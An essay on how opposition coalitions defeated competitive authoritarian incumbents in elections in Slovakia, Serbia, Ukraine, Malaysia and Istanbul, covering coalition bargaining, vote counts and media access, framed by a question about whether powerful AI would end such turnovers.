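# How opposition coalitions defeated competitive authoritarian rulers in elections, and whether powerful AI would end that possibility

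## What is a competitive authoritarian regime, and how can its ruler lose an election?

In a competitive authoritarian regime, the opposition can contest and sometimes win elections, but the terms heavily favour the incumbent, meaning the ruler or ruling party in office. Opposition parties campaign openly, and the result is not certain beforehand. But the incumbent controls or influences most of what decides an election besides the voters: television, public money, the courts, the police and often the people who count the ballots.

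Opposition coalitions have nevertheless beaten such incumbents in Slovakia in 1998, Serbia in 2000, Ukraine in 2004 and Malaysia in 2018. In 2019, an opposition candidate won the Istanbul mayoralty twice in three months against Turkey's governing party. All of these incumbents relied on large numbers of people to keep elections unfair, and those people could stop cooperating. Some observers worry that powerful AI would make such rulers impossible to vote out, because AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. How justified that worry is depends on what the oppositions needed to win.

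### Real competition on an unfair field

The term "competitive authoritarian" comes from the political scientists Steven Levitsky of Harvard and Lucan Way of Toronto. Their paper *Elections Without Democracy* (2002) describes regimes that are not democratic but still have four arenas in which an opposition can challenge the ruler and occasionally remove him: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media.

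Most serious challenges come through elections, but Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010) also gives examples from legislatures, courts and the media. Parliament challenged the president in Russia in 1993 and in Belarus in 1996. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 1997 against President Alberto Fujimori's bid for a third term. Independent newspapers still publish in many of these countries, although often only a small urban elite reads them.

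Incumbents fight back in the same places. Fujimori got his third candidacy in 2000 because he controlled the judges and the electoral authorities, and Belarus's constitutional court stopped the impeachment that parliament had begun. In Ukraine the head of the president's administration sent the main television stations written orders on how to cover events. In Malaysia a packed judiciary allowed Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad to imprison his chief rival, Anwar Ibrahim. (Two decades later Mahathir and Anwar joined forces against the party Mahathir had once led, and won.)

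In their 2010 book, Levitsky and Way tightened the definition. A regime belongs to the type if civilians run it, if people generally regard elections as the main way to gain power, and if the incumbent's abuse of the state violates at least one of three things that democracy requires: free elections, broad civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field. They added the level playing field to the usual list because much of the tilting happens between elections and violates no obvious liberty. For example, a government whose business friends own all the television stations may not have violated press freedom, as it plainly would by closing a newspaper.

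Every governing party has some advantage, so Levitsky and Way call a playing field uneven only when the incumbent widely abuses state institutions for party ends, the abuse systematically favours one side, and it seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete. They report, for example, that Mexico's ruling party admitted to spending thirteen times as much on campaigning as its two main rivals combined in 1994, and that Taiwan's could outspend its opponents by more than fifty to one.

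In a full autocracy, the opposition has no workable legal route to executive power. Some full autocracies, such as China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia, have no national democratic institutions at all. Others hold elections for show. *Competitive Authoritarianism* places an election in this category if it meets any one of three criteria: the authorities regularly exclude major candidates, repression prevents the opposition from campaigning publicly, or fraud is so massive that the official result bears almost no relation to how people voted. The book's examples are Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War. Unlike officials in a competitive authoritarian regime, officials in these countries don't have to worry about losing.

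The line between competitive authoritarianism and democracy is harder to draw, because a well-known school of thought, associated with Adam Przeworski, treats the possibility that the government will lose as the mark of democracy. On that view, a competitive authoritarian ruler who lost an election would have been governing a democracy. Levitsky and Way reply that between 1990 and 2008, elections in Albania, Kenya, Ukraine, Zambia and elsewhere were uncertain, and incumbents sometimes lost them, even though the contests were far from fair. They seem right, so an incumbent's defeat shows that a regime was competitive, but not whether it was democratic before the vote or became so afterwards.

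### Why hold an election one might lose?

These rulers hold elections partly because outsiders demanded them. When the Cold War ended, many dictatorships lost the superpower that had funded them, and the remaining source of money was the West. In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would link economic aid to democratisation and human rights, and the European Union admitted only full democracies. Sub-Saharan Africa had 29 legally single-party regimes in 1989 and none in 1994. But donors mostly checked whether a country held multiparty elections, and gave much less attention to who owned the television stations. A ruler could therefore satisfy them with an unfair election, and by Levitsky and Way's count 33 regimes were doing something like this by 1995.

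Foreign pressure does not fully explain why these regimes hold elections, since few dropped them once it eased. By 2019, China and Russia had become alternative patrons, and Western governments had lost much of their interest in promoting democracy. Yet Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, found that only five of the 35 regimes they had studied from the early 1990s had hardened into full autocracy by that year.

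They give two domestic reasons for this. First, voters like being able to throw out a bad government, and no rival system has the appeal that communism or fascism once had. The second reason is what they call pluralism by default. Many autocrats would rather not face competition but lack the party organisation and enough reliable police to suppress it. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and brought down the president. In Madagascar in 2002, the army stood aside after a stolen election.

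Rulers also usually expect to win. Milošević did not have to face the voters in September 2000. The Yugoslav parliament had previously chosen the federal president, and his term had most of a year left. In July his allies in parliament amended the constitution within a few hours so that he could stand in a popular vote, and he then called that vote early. He probably would not have done this if he had thought defeat likely.

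Incumbents who expected to win but find themselves losing have to choose between stealing the election openly, which risks isolation abroad and conflict at home, and letting the count proceed, which may mean losing power. Still, 19 of the 35 regimes in the 2010 study lasted fifteen years or more.

### Winning, proving it and taking office

To change the government through such an election, an opposition must do three things. It must win more votes than the incumbent or, in a parliamentary system, enough seats. It must prove that it won, which is difficult when the incumbent appoints the commission that announces the result. And it must take office, which happens only if the incumbent agrees to leave or if the police, soldiers, judges, officials and allies the incumbent depends on stop carrying out its wishes. Political scientists call the latter defection.

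In an established democracy, the count and the handover follow from the vote more or less automatically, but in Serbia in 2000 they did not. OSCE's *Yugoslav election results must be published in detail* (2000), a statement from the election-observing office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, relays an account from Belgrade of how the result was announced two days after the vote. The chairman of the federal election commission took a piece of paper from his pocket and, with no deliberation, announced that the opposition's Vojislav Koštunica had 48 per cent and Milošević 40, which would have meant a second round. Independent counts based on certified results from an overwhelming number of polling stations had Koštunica more than 15 points ahead, probably with enough votes to win outright.

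Even an undisputed win might not have put Koštunica in office. OSCE/ODIHR's *Elections in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (2000) records that a few days before the vote, the federal prime minister announced that Milošević could remain president until July 2001 whoever won. The federal presidency was also only one of the offices that mattered. Milošević's party remained in the government of Serbia, the larger of Yugoslavia's two republics, until a separate election that December.

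The tasks also affect one another. People who expect the ruler to steal the result may not bother to vote, and an official who thinks the ruler will survive has a reason to count in the ruler's favor. An electoral turnover occurs when the ruler loses an election and leaves office, as in Slovakia and Malaysia. The turnover is an electoral revolution if the ruler falsifies or refuses to accept the result and mass protest then forces the ruler out, as in Serbia and Ukraine.

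### The five elections

The percentages below are the election authorities' own. For Serbia they are shares of all ballots cast, spoiled ones included.

| Election | Incumbent | Challenger | First official result | Corrected or repeated result | Turnout | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, parliament, 25–26 September 1998 | Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar (HZDS) | Four opposition parties, the largest being the SDK | HZDS 27.0%, 43 seats; SDK 26.3%, 42 seats; the four parties together 93 of 150 seats | None; all parties accepted the result | 84.2% | Mečiar's cabinet resigned; a four-party government took office on 30 October |
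| Serbia, Yugoslav federal presidency, 24 September 2000 | President Slobodan Milošević | Vojislav Koštunica (Democratic Opposition of Serbia) | Koštunica 48.96%, Milošević 38.62%; run-off called | Koštunica 50.24%, Milošević 37.15% | About 71.5% (revised count) | Mass protest on 5 October; Milošević conceded within two days |
| Ukraine, presidency, run-off of 21 November 2004 | Prime Minister Viktor Yanukovych, chosen successor of President Leonid Kuchma | Viktor Yushchenko | Yanukovych 49.5%, Yushchenko 46.6% | Repeat vote of 26 December: Yushchenko 52.0%, Yanukovych 44.2% | About 77% (repeat vote) | Mass protest; the Supreme Court ordered the repeat; Yushchenko took office in January 2005 |
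| Malaysia, parliament, 9 May 2018 | Prime Minister Najib Razak (Barisan Nasional) | Mahathir Mohamad (Pakatan Harapan) | Pakatan Harapan 113 of 222 seats, Barisan Nasional 79 | None | About 82% | Mahathir became prime minister the next day |
| Istanbul, mayoralty, 31 March 2019 | Binali Yıldırım, candidate of Turkey's ruling AKP | Ekrem İmamoğlu (CHP) | İmamoğlu 48.8%, Yıldırım 48.6%; margin about 13,700 votes | Rerun of 23 June: İmamoğlu 54.2%, Yıldırım 45.0%; margin about 806,000 votes | About 84% both times | The election council annulled the first vote; Yıldırım conceded the second |

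In Slovakia's 1998 election, the incumbent Mečiar's party won the most votes, but he lost because the opposition won a majority of seats. *Final Result* (Statistical Office of the Slovak Republic, 1998) records 907,103 votes for his Movement for a Democratic Slovakia (HZDS) and 884,497 for the Slovak Democratic Coalition (SDK), a gap of about 0.7% of the 3,359,176 valid votes. His only remaining coalition partner, the Slovak National Party, had 14 seats, which gave the two parties 57 when a majority required 76. The four opposition parties had 93, which was also enough to change the constitution, according to *Opposition wins 93 of 150 seats* (Nicholson, 1998).

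For a few weeks, the opposition's victory was less secure than it looks. Lörinczová (1998), in *Old Parliament has 30 days*, explained that Mečiar had a month to convene the new parliament, and that the constitution did not specify whether the largest party or the party most able to find partners should get the first chance to form a government. The speaker of the old parliament, a senior HZDS member, announced that he would ask HZDS. According to SME's *Slovak PM to be asked to form government*, Mečiar's only hope was the Party of the Democratic Left, a reformed communist party. Its 23 seats would have lifted him from 57 to 80, so the victory depended on the party keeping its word after the election. It stayed with the opposition. Its chairman became the new speaker on 29 October and, as The Slovak Spectator (1998) reported, asked the SDK's leader, Mikuláš Dzurinda, to form the cabinet.

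In Serbia, Koštunica needed more than half of the votes to avoid a run-off. The final official result, which RFE/RL (2000) reported on 28 September, left him about one percentage point short. The revised count, which StrategyPage's *Balkans* (2000) carried in October, put him a quarter of a point over. His own total had hardly changed, but the revised count included about 125,000 fewer votes for Milošević, which lowered the overall total enough to give Koštunica a majority. Other accounts give him 51.7 per cent, his share when spoiled ballots are excluded.

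The total amount of fraud is less clear. Levitsky and Way put it at roughly a tenth of the vote in both Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, which was enough to alter the outcome but too little to make voting pointless. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the revision of Serbia's results, which widened Koštunica's lead by less than three points, though the revision may have missed a good deal of fraud. OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Serbia Federal Republic of Yugoslavia Parliamentary Election 23 December 2000* (2001) mentions that the Belgrade prosecutor later indicted the commission's chair and three of its members for fraud and abuse of office.

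Ukraine and Istanbul both voted again, Ukraine after its Supreme Court threw out a count that officials had falsified for the incumbent's candidate, and Istanbul after Turkey's Supreme Election Council annulled a March election that the opposition had won. İmamoğlu's margin in Istanbul was almost sixty times larger in the second vote. By the council's own totals, he gained some 570,000 votes and Yıldırım lost about 220,000, at almost the same turnout. Many people in Istanbul evidently changed their vote or their mind about voting in those three months, probably because of the annulment.

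### Do all five belong in the category?

Slovakia is the most doubtful case. *Competitive Authoritarianism* lists it as a competitive authoritarian regime from 1993 to 1998, but one could also call it an illiberal democracy, the writer Fareed Zakaria's term for a country whose freely elected government routinely ignores the constitutional limits on its power. OSCE/ODIHR's *The Slovak Republic Parliamentary Elections 25 and 26 September 1998* supports that reading fairly well. The observers found the voting "correct and acceptable", the tabulation efficient and the results accurate. The main private television station leaned towards the opposition.

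The same observers describe a government bending the rules. Public television, the only channel that reached the whole country, largely favoured the ruling parties. Four months before the vote, Mečiar's majority changed the election law so that parties no longer benefited from running as a coalition. The law also forbade campaigning on private radio and television, and the election commission kept domestic observers away from the count. By then, the EU and NATO had left Slovakia out of their fast-track accession talks because of Mečiar's record, as RFE/RL (1998) noted.

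Levitsky and Way generally dislike labels such as "illiberal democracy" because they imply that a regime is democratic even though its elections are unfair. This objection is weaker for Slovakia, where the unfairness was fairly mild and the count was honest. The opposition's win doesn't show whether Slovakia was a democracy, since competitive authoritarian rulers can, by definition, lose elections. It may be enough to say that Slovakia was near the democratic edge of the category, so its opposition could prove its victory much more easily than the others could. We can learn from its case how an opposition wins votes and forms a majority, but little about how to beat a ruler who cheats at the count.

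Serbia in 2000 was near the opposite edge, close to full autocracy. In the four months before that year's election, police detained about 2,500 political activists, according to a Belgrade human-rights group cited by OSCE/ODIHR. A former president of Serbia disappeared in August. Police raided and closed the offices of the main domestic observer group, and the state broadcaster gave 70 per cent of its political news time to Milošević, his government and its parties, without one critical remark. Yet opposition candidates could hold public meetings largely without overt state interference, some independent outlets kept operating, and the result still reflected the votes, so Serbia remained narrowly competitive by the tests for full autocracy.

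Ukraine and Malaysia raise fewer doubts. Levitsky and Way date the Ukrainian regime from 1992 to 2004 and Malaysia's from 1957, making it one of the longest-lived in their study. By 2019 they had removed both countries from their list, in effect giving the new governments the benefit of the doubt.

Turkey was on that 2019 list, but Istanbul is a limited example because the contest was for a city, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government kept the national courts, police and broadcasters throughout. Losing the country's largest city was a serious blow to the AKP, but a ruler can survive such a loss, so he may accept a local defeat when he would resist losing the presidency. İmamoğlu's two victories therefore show a good deal about how an opposition can win votes in an unfair election and protect the count, but much less about how it could get a national ruler to leave.

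## How did divided opposition parties agree to work together?

None of the five challengers could have won with only one party's supporters, so each needed other opposition parties to join them or at least stay off the ballot. Many of those parties had spent years fighting one another. They all wanted the incumbent gone but disagreed about who should replace him.

### How a majority can lose

Suppose three candidates contest a single seat, and whoever gets the most votes wins. The incumbent has the support of 40 per cent of voters, opposition party A has 35 per cent and opposition party B has 25 per cent. If all three stand, the incumbent wins even though 60 per cent of voters wanted someone else. If one opposition party withdraws and its supporters all move to the other, the opposition wins by 60 to 40. Both parties gain from having a single challenger, but each would rather be that challenger.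 Each may hold out in the hope that the other will give way, and if neither does, the incumbent wins.

The smaller party, B, may be the better choice to provide the joint candidate if its supporters are less willing to switch than A's. Party A's size gives it an advantage, because if B withdraws and all its supporters still vote, A needs just over three-fifths of them to beat the incumbent, whereas B would need more than 70 per cent of A's. But if half of B's supporters prefer the incumbent to A, while nearly all of A's would tolerate B, then B should provide the candidate. The Malaysian opposition faced a similar situation in 2018.

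In *Opposing Power*, the political scientist Elvin Ong (2022) gives South Korea as the classic example of an opposition failing to unite. In 1987 mass protests forced the military government to allow a direct presidential election, and two opposition leaders, Kim Young Sam and Kim Dae Jung, both insisted on standing. They won 28 and 27 per cent of the vote, and the government's candidate, Roh Tae Woo, won the presidency with 36.6 per cent.

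Cooperation is easier in parliamentary elections with many single-seat districts than in presidential elections, because a party that gives up one district can get another in exchange, which is impossible when there is only one presidency. Ong imagines eight districts in which the ruling party has 40 per cent of the vote everywhere and two opposition parties have 30 per cent each. The ruling party wins all eight if both opposition parties contest every district, but the opposition wins all eight if each party contests a different four.

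Proportional representation removes most of the problem. If A and B run separate lists in a country that distributes seats according to votes, they get about 60 per cent of the seats between them and can form a government afterwards. The main remaining risk is the threshold, the minimum share of the vote that a party needs to get any seats. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and B's 25 per cent is actually split between one party with 5 per cent and five parties with 4 per cent each. The five small parties get no seats. The seats are divided among the parties that won the other 80 per cent of the vote, so the incumbent gets half of them with 40 per cent. To prevent this, the small parties have to share a list, but nobody has to give up a candidacy.

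### Why most oppositions stay divided

Opposition parties seldom unite, even though they have much to gain from it. The political scientist Michael Wahman studied 111 competitive authoritarian elections and found a coordinated opposition in only about a fifth of them. In *Offices and policies* (2011), he concluded that parties were more likely to form a coalition when conditions favoured an opposition victory and when their policies differed clearly from the government's. Both factors mattered more than the electoral system.

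The second factor is what a party can gain by waiting. Wahman (2012) explains in *Uniting Against Autocrats* that many parties in these regimes attract voters with jobs, contracts and local favours more than with a programme. Such a party can work with almost anyone, including the ruler. It may do better to run alone, win a few local seats and then trade its support for benefits. Raila Odinga's party in Kenya did this after the 1997 election, when it merged with the ruling party it had just run against. A party whose supporters object to the government's policies cannot side with the ruler as easily.

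Even parties that want to unite may not trust one another. In *Coordination among Opposition Parties in Authoritarian Elections* (2008), political scientist Jennifer Gandhi considers a deal in which party B stands aside for party A's presidential candidate in return for an important ministry. Once elected, A's leader may refuse to appoint anyone from B. If the constitution allows him to dissolve parliament or declare a state of emergency, he can do B even more harm. Gandhi therefore expected parties to cooperate less when the presidency was powerful and they thought the ruler might really leave. A test on presidential elections between 1946 and 2002 gave this some support, but it was fairly rough. It measured cooperation mainly by the vote share of the leading opposition candidate, and a popular candidate can do well without any deal.

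Wahman and Gandhi seem to disagree about whether a good chance of victory helps opposition parties cooperate, but both may be right. A chance of winning gives parties a reason to negotiate a deal, but also more reason to break it, so a lot depends on whether the partners can punish a leader who breaks it.

### A Slovak law that backfired

In Slovakia, the government itself pushed opposition parties to unite. The country votes as one constituency under proportional representation, so they did not need a joint candidate. But five of them planned to run together as the Slovak Democratic Coalition (SDK) because the smaller ones were unlikely to reach the 5 per cent threshold alone. Mečiar's majority responded with a bill that applied the threshold separately to each party in a coalition.

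In March 1998 The Slovak Spectator used the latest poll to estimate the effects of this. The SDK would lose its three smaller parties, which together had 7.6 per cent. An alliance of three Hungarian parties would need 15 per cent of the vote, in a country where Hungarians made up 11 per cent of the population.

Parliament passed the law on 20 May. The law also banned joint lists, according to observers from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe. But parties could still merge, and NDI, an American institute that supports democratic parties abroad, counted eight opposition parties that became two. Beblavý (1998) reported in *SDK established as single party* that the SDK's congress approved the change on 4 July, amid poor polls and rumours of disarray.

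Mečiar's party, HZDS, then asked the Supreme Court to cancel the SDK's registration, arguing that it was still a coalition. The argument had some merit, since the five original parties continued to exist, but the court rejected the request on 14 August, according to PACE. The merger also solved the problem of trust, because the partners were bargaining over places on a list, and once a candidate has won a seat, the other parties cannot take it back.

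Two other opposition parties, the Party of Civic Understanding and the Party of the Democratic Left, stayed out. They had 17 and 10 per cent respectively in a May poll that NDI cites, so neither had to worry about the threshold. The Slovak opposition therefore ran as four separate parties and didn't need to agree on a government until after the election.

### Sharing a presidency in Serbia and Ukraine

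Serbia's opposition had only one presidency to offer and a poor record of keeping promises. An alliance called Zajedno ("Together") won local elections in Belgrade and several other cities in late 1996 but collapsed within a year. Vuk Drašković, the leader of the Serbian Renewal Movement, said that Zoran Đinđić of the Democratic Party had broken a promise to support him for the Serbian presidency. Drašković's councillors then helped Milošević's party vote Đinđić out as mayor of Belgrade.

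In 2000, 18 parties, many of them tiny, formed the Democratic Opposition of Serbia and nominated Koštunica. Đinđić had a much stronger organisation, but polls suggested that Koštunica was the one who could beat Milošević. Koštunica was a nationalist who had criticised NATO's bombing of the country the year before, and he had a reputation for never making deals with the regime. Đinđić stood aside and ran the campaign, and later became the alliance's choice for prime minister of Serbia, arguably the more powerful job.

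Gandhi's argument helps explain why the others could accept this. Formally, the federal presidency was a fairly weak office. Milošević's power came from his hold over the ruling party and the police, and Koštunica would not inherit that. His party was also too small to govern without the other parties.

Drašković refused to join and ran his own candidate, Vojislav Mihailović, who got about 3 per cent. This split could have forced Koštunica into a run-off, since he only just got the majority he needed to avoid one. With most of Mihailović's votes, he would have had a majority even on the first official count, which put him short of it.

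Ukraine's presidency was much stronger, and Yushchenko built his coalition in two stages. In July 2004 Yulia Tymoshenko, who led a smaller opposition bloc, agreed not to run and to campaign for him. In return, he privately promised to nominate her as prime minister. The Socialist leader, Oleksandr Moroz, did run. He came third in the first round with almost 6 per cent, while Yushchenko and Yanukovych each had slightly under 40. A week later he endorsed Yushchenko for the run-off. This fits Gandhi's expectation that run-offs encourage minor candidates to enter, because a candidate who loses in the first round can bargain with the votes he has won.

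Moroz's main demand was a constitutional change that would move powers from the president to parliament. A promise to do this is usually hard to believe. Kenya's opposition parties had a similar understanding in 2002, but Gandhi doubts that it could have reassured anyone, because only the winner could carry it out and, once elected, he would have no reason to. Ukraine's parliament passed the amendments on 8 December as part of a wider settlement with the outgoing president's side. Because this happened before the repeat vote, Moroz did not have to rely on Yushchenko's goodwill after the election.

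### Mahathir and Anwar

Malaysia's opposition parties had the most past conflict to overcome. In 1987, when Mahathir was prime minister, his government detained leaders of the Democratic Action Party (DAP). In 1998 he sacked his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim. The police arrested Anwar and gave him a black eye in custody, and he later went to prison. His wife, Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, founded the party now called PKR to oppose Mahathir. In 2016 Mahathir left the ruling party, UMNO, over a scandal in which billions of dollars disappeared from a state investment fund, and founded his own party, Bersatu.

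Bersatu joined PKR, the DAP and Amanah in an alliance called Pakatan Harapan. They were very different parties. The DAP is secular and draws most of its support from the Chinese and Indian minorities. Bersatu gave full membership only to Malays and other indigenous groups. PKR is multi-ethnic. Amanah had recently split from PAS, Malaysia's conservative Islamic party.

Malaysia's opposition parties had been dividing up districts since 1990. Ong, who interviewed 15 opposition leaders, describes an informal rule by which the DAP took districts with few Malay voters, PAS took those with a large Malay majority, and a centrist party took the mixed ones. One leader said PKR's districts were roughly 45 to 55 per cent Malay. The rule worked because a district's ethnic make-up was a good guide to which party could win there, so parties had little to gain by exaggerating their strength.

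Without such a guide, the parties still fought over seats. In the 2016 Sarawak state election, the DAP and PKR both wanted six newly drawn districts where neither had an electoral record. A poll they commissioned showed the DAP ahead in five. PKR replied that the poll had measured support for parties, not candidates, and both parties ran in all six districts.

Pakatan Harapan settled its national deal much earlier than previous alliances had. The Malaysian Insight's *Dr Mahathir is prime minister if Pakatan wins GE14* (2018) reports the terms the four parties announced on 7 January, four months before the vote. Of the 165 seats in Peninsular Malaysia, Bersatu would contest 52, PKR 51, the DAP 35 and Amanah 27. Mahathir would be prime minister and Wan Azizah his deputy. The new government would seek a royal pardon for Anwar, who was in prison again, and Anwar would then replace Mahathir as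 prime minister.

PKR had held out for weeks. Sources told The Malaysian Insight that it wanted the most seats to contest, a commitment to institutional reform, and Anwar as prime minister within a year. It didn't get the most seats, and the announced terms tied the handover to Anwar's pardon without giving a date. Amanah gave up the most. Mahathir credited its generosity for the agreement (Chan 2018, *Amanah key ingredient in Pakatan seat negotiations, says Dr Mahathir*).

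All the party heads signed the deal, and Malaysiakini quotes the alliance's secretary-general calling it binding, but no court was going to enforce it. PKR's real protection was that a Malaysian prime minister needs a majority in parliament, so its MPs could remove Mahathir if he broke his word. The partners of a directly elected president usually cannot do this. Mahathir was also 92, which made it easier to believe that he would not stay long.

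The parties agreed last on a common logo, partly because of government interference. On 5 April the Registrar of Societies temporarily suspended Bersatu. The next day the four parties announced that they would all use PKR's symbol (Azmi and Wahari, 2018, *Malaysian Opposition Unites Under Anwar’s Party Logo*). Bersatu's candidates could therefore still stand with a party symbol next to their names, and Mahathir told a press conference that the suspension would not keep them out (Malay Mail, 2018). The symbol, an eye, refers to the black eye police gave Anwar in 1998.

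Giving up its logo was hardest for the DAP, whose rocket had been on ballot papers at 11 general elections. Its veteran leader Lim Kit Siang called the decision "most painful and heart-wrenching". But the change probably helped the party's candidates. Malaysian ballots show a candidate's name and a logo, and Ong points out that some Malay voters who would never have marked a rocket might accept the symbol of a moderate, multi-ethnic party.

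The larger parties kept making concessions after the election. ISEAS (2018), a research institute in Singapore, counted 14 cabinet posts for the three smallest partners (Bersatu, Amanah and Warisan, an ally from the state of Sabah) and 13 for PKR and the DAP together, although the three smallest held only about a quarter of the government's parliamentary seats.

### Istanbul's silent partner

In Istanbul, the opposition's most important partner never formally joined its alliance. That alliance was between İmamoğlu's Republican People's Party (CHP), which is secular and centre-left, and the nationalist İYİ Party. The two parties divided up Turkey's cities for the 2019 local elections, much as Malaysia's opposition parties shared out districts. İYİ ran no one for mayor of Istanbul, and CHP stood aside for İYİ in other cities.

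The pro-Kurdish HDP was a harder problem. It had won more than a million votes in Istanbul in the 2018 parliamentary election, many times İmamoğlu's margin in March 2019, so he almost certainly could not have won if it had run a serious candidate. But many İYİ supporters regarded the HDP as the political wing of an armed Kurdish movement and would not have accepted it as an ally. The HDP solved this by fielding no candidate in Istanbul and several other western cities and urging its supporters to vote against the governing alliance. It did not publicly ask for posts in return, and what it gained was the AKP's defeat. Three days before the rerun, a letter became public in which Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the armed movement, called on the HDP to stay neutral, but the party said its position had not changed.

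This kind of arrangement needs very little trust because neither side has promised the other much. Parties can defeat a mayor this way, but they could hardly form a government without saying who would be in it.

### Do voters follow their leaders into a coalition?

The single-seat example assumed that when a party withdraws, its supporters move to its ally, which party leaders know is doubtful. In 1999 the DAP allied with PAS, and the DAP's three top leaders all lost their seats. DAP politicians told Ong that Chinese voters had punished the party for working with Islamists. Before the 2013 election, the DAP tried to prepare its members better. Between 2001 and 2004, when the parties were not allied, about two-thirds of the articles on other opposition parties in the DAP's newsletter attacked them or explained why the DAP couldn't work with them. Between 2010 and 2013, more than 80 per cent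 were favourable.

Gandhi and Ong, in *Committed or Conditional Democrats?* (2019), tested the problem with a telephone survey in August and September 2017, before Pakatan Harapan had announced who would lead its government. They interviewed 2,195 opposition supporters in Peninsular Malaysia, of whom 1,277 backed one of the alliance's four parties and 918 backed PAS. Respondents said how likely they were to vote for the alliance, heard one of three statements chosen at random, and then answered the same question again. The control group heard that the alliance might win enough seats to govern if it stayed together. The second group also heard that the DAP would have the most seats and its leader would become prime minister, and the third group heard this about Bersatu instead.

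At the start, more than 90 per cent of the alliance's supporters intended to vote for it. Among Bersatu supporters who heard that the DAP would lead the government, support fell by 32 percentage points compared with those in the control group. In a regression, this drop was 30 points larger than the drop among supporters of the other three parties. DAP supporters who heard that Bersatu would lead showed no significant change.

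Gandhi and Ong attribute the difference to the alternatives each group had. A Malay voter who disliked the DAP could return to UMNO or choose PAS. A DAP supporter could only stay at home, since most Chinese and Indian voters had already abandoned the ruling coalition. Amanah was as new as Bersatu, yet its supporters, if anything, reacted better than others to the prospect of a DAP government, which counts against the idea that supporters of small parties simply dislike being led by big ones.

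They acknowledge that ethnic prejudice is harder to rule out. They point out that more than two-thirds of the Bersatu and PAS supporters who gave a reason for disliking the DAP said it did not represent majority interests, and interpret this as an objection to its policies. The answer could equally well be a polite way of saying that the DAP is a Chinese party, but the practical problem for the alliance was the same either way.

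The survey also had a low response rate, with fewer than 6 per cent of the people called taking part. The sample included only roughly 300 Bersatu supporters, about a quarter of the alliance's voters, or around 100 in each group. And telling an interviewer that one might desert is easier than doing it. Still, the effect was large, and it suggests why the alliance chose Mahathir. Although he led one of its newest parties, that party's voters were the most likely to leave.

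Gandhi and Ong estimate that if 30 per cent of Bersatu's supporters had defected, the alliance would have lost between 5 and 12 of the 40 seats that it took from the ruling coalition. It won 113 seats, one more than it needed, so they conclude that it would have been defeated. This leaves out Warisan, whose seats gave the new government 121 in ISEAS's count. Losing 5 seats would have left it with 116 and a majority, but losing 12 would have left it short, with 109. The experiment also doesn't show how many doubtful voters Mahathir's nomination kept, because it took place several months before he was nominated.

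### How much unity is enough?

Resnick (2011), in *Are Electoral Coalitions Harmful for Democratic Consolidation in Africa?*, found that opposition coalitions in Africa's electoral democracies since 2000 had rarely beaten incumbents and were competitive only when major opposition parties took part. An alliance of many small parties may look impressive but bring few votes. Most of the 18 parties in Serbia's opposition coalition probably mattered less for the votes they brought than as a sign that the opposition had stopped quarreling.

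But not every major party has to join, as Malaysia shows. In 2013 the opposition alliance included PAS and won 51 per cent of the vote, but it still lost because a heavily skewed electoral map gave the ruling coalition 133 of the 222 seats with 47 per cent. In 2018 PAS ran separately in more than 150 districts. Candidates and academics told Gandhi and Ong that the ruling coalition had paid it to do so to split the opposition vote. A December 2017 poll suggested that three-way contests and new district boundaries would probably give the government a two-thirds majority, but the narrower alliance won.

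According to Ong, most voters who wanted the government out simply ignored PAS and voted for Pakatan Harapan. PAS probably took votes from UMNO as well, since both appealed to Malay Muslims. So a party that stays out is dangerous only if its supporters would otherwise have voted for the challenger. Of course, the alliance had also gained Mahathir and a huge corruption scandal since 2013, and the comparison can't separate these from the departure of PAS. (Whether coalitions in general cause such victories is a separate question, taken up later.)

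Electoral rules also determine how divided an opposition can be and still win. Slovakia's four opposition parties could safely compete with one another because each cleared the threshold for entering parliament. Koštunica needed more than half of the vote to win outright, so even a rival with 3 per cent was a danger. In Istanbul, the small Islamist Felicity Party kept its own candidate in March 2019 and took around 100,000 votes, several times İmamoğlu's winning margin.

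An agreement between opposition parties is not enough to defeat an incumbent who has a majority. Erdoğan won more than half of the vote in the first round of the 2014 and 2018 presidential elections, so he would have won even if all the votes against him had been combined, although Ong attributes these victories partly to the opposition's failure to agree on one candidate. The opposition needed to win over some of his voters, and a broader coalition can make that harder if it includes a party those voters dislike. Hungary's opposition united six parties in 2022, from the left to the formerly far-right Jobbik, and lost heavily.

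## How did the oppositions reach voters when the incumbent dominated the media?

In all five contests the state broadcaster favoured the incumbent, and in most the biggest private broadcasters did too. But each opposition had at least a few outlets outside the incumbent's control, ranging from Slovakia's most popular television channel to a website run from London. Some of these outlets changed people's minds about the government. Others mostly showed people who already disliked it that many others did too, which matters a lot when an opposition's supporters have given up voting.

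### Slovakia's most popular channel

Slovakia's opposition had by far the best access to television. TV Markíza, a private channel launched in 1996, had 49 per cent of the audience in April 1998, against 19.5 per cent for state television (Nicholson 1998, *Commercial TV Markíza plays favorites, wins trust*). More viewers also trusted its news than state television's. But Markíza was not neutral. Its director and co-owner, Pavol Rusko, said openly that he favoured the opposition because it supported democracy and wanted to join the EU and NATO. In one six-week period, Markíza's main evening news ran seven items about Rudolf Schuster, the mayor of Košice, and five about all the country's other mayors combined, according to the broadcasting council. Schuster then founded the Party of Civic Understanding, one of the four opposition parties.

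Slovaks therefore got biased news from both sides. According to RFE/RL's *Slovakia* (1998), an Italian group monitoring the campaign for the OSCE found that the opposition got 73 per cent of Markíza's campaign coverage, none of it negative, while the government got 82 per cent of the time on state radio. A Slovak project, MEMO 98, found Markíza's news more balanced in the first two weeks of the campaign, with 42 per cent for the opposition and 33 per cent for the government. On state television, the government got 61 per cent and the opposition 15 per cent.

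Closing Markíza would have been awkward for Mečiar because a foreign investor, Central European Media Enterprises, owned 49 per cent of it. Rusko claimed that he had refused offers from Mečiar for the station. Ten days before the vote, about 25 private guards hired by a businessman took over the newsroom and fired Rusko and more than 20 employees. The Slovak Spectator's *Markíza stormed for second time* (1998) reports that the staff overpowered the guards while crowds chanted "Give us back our Markíza".

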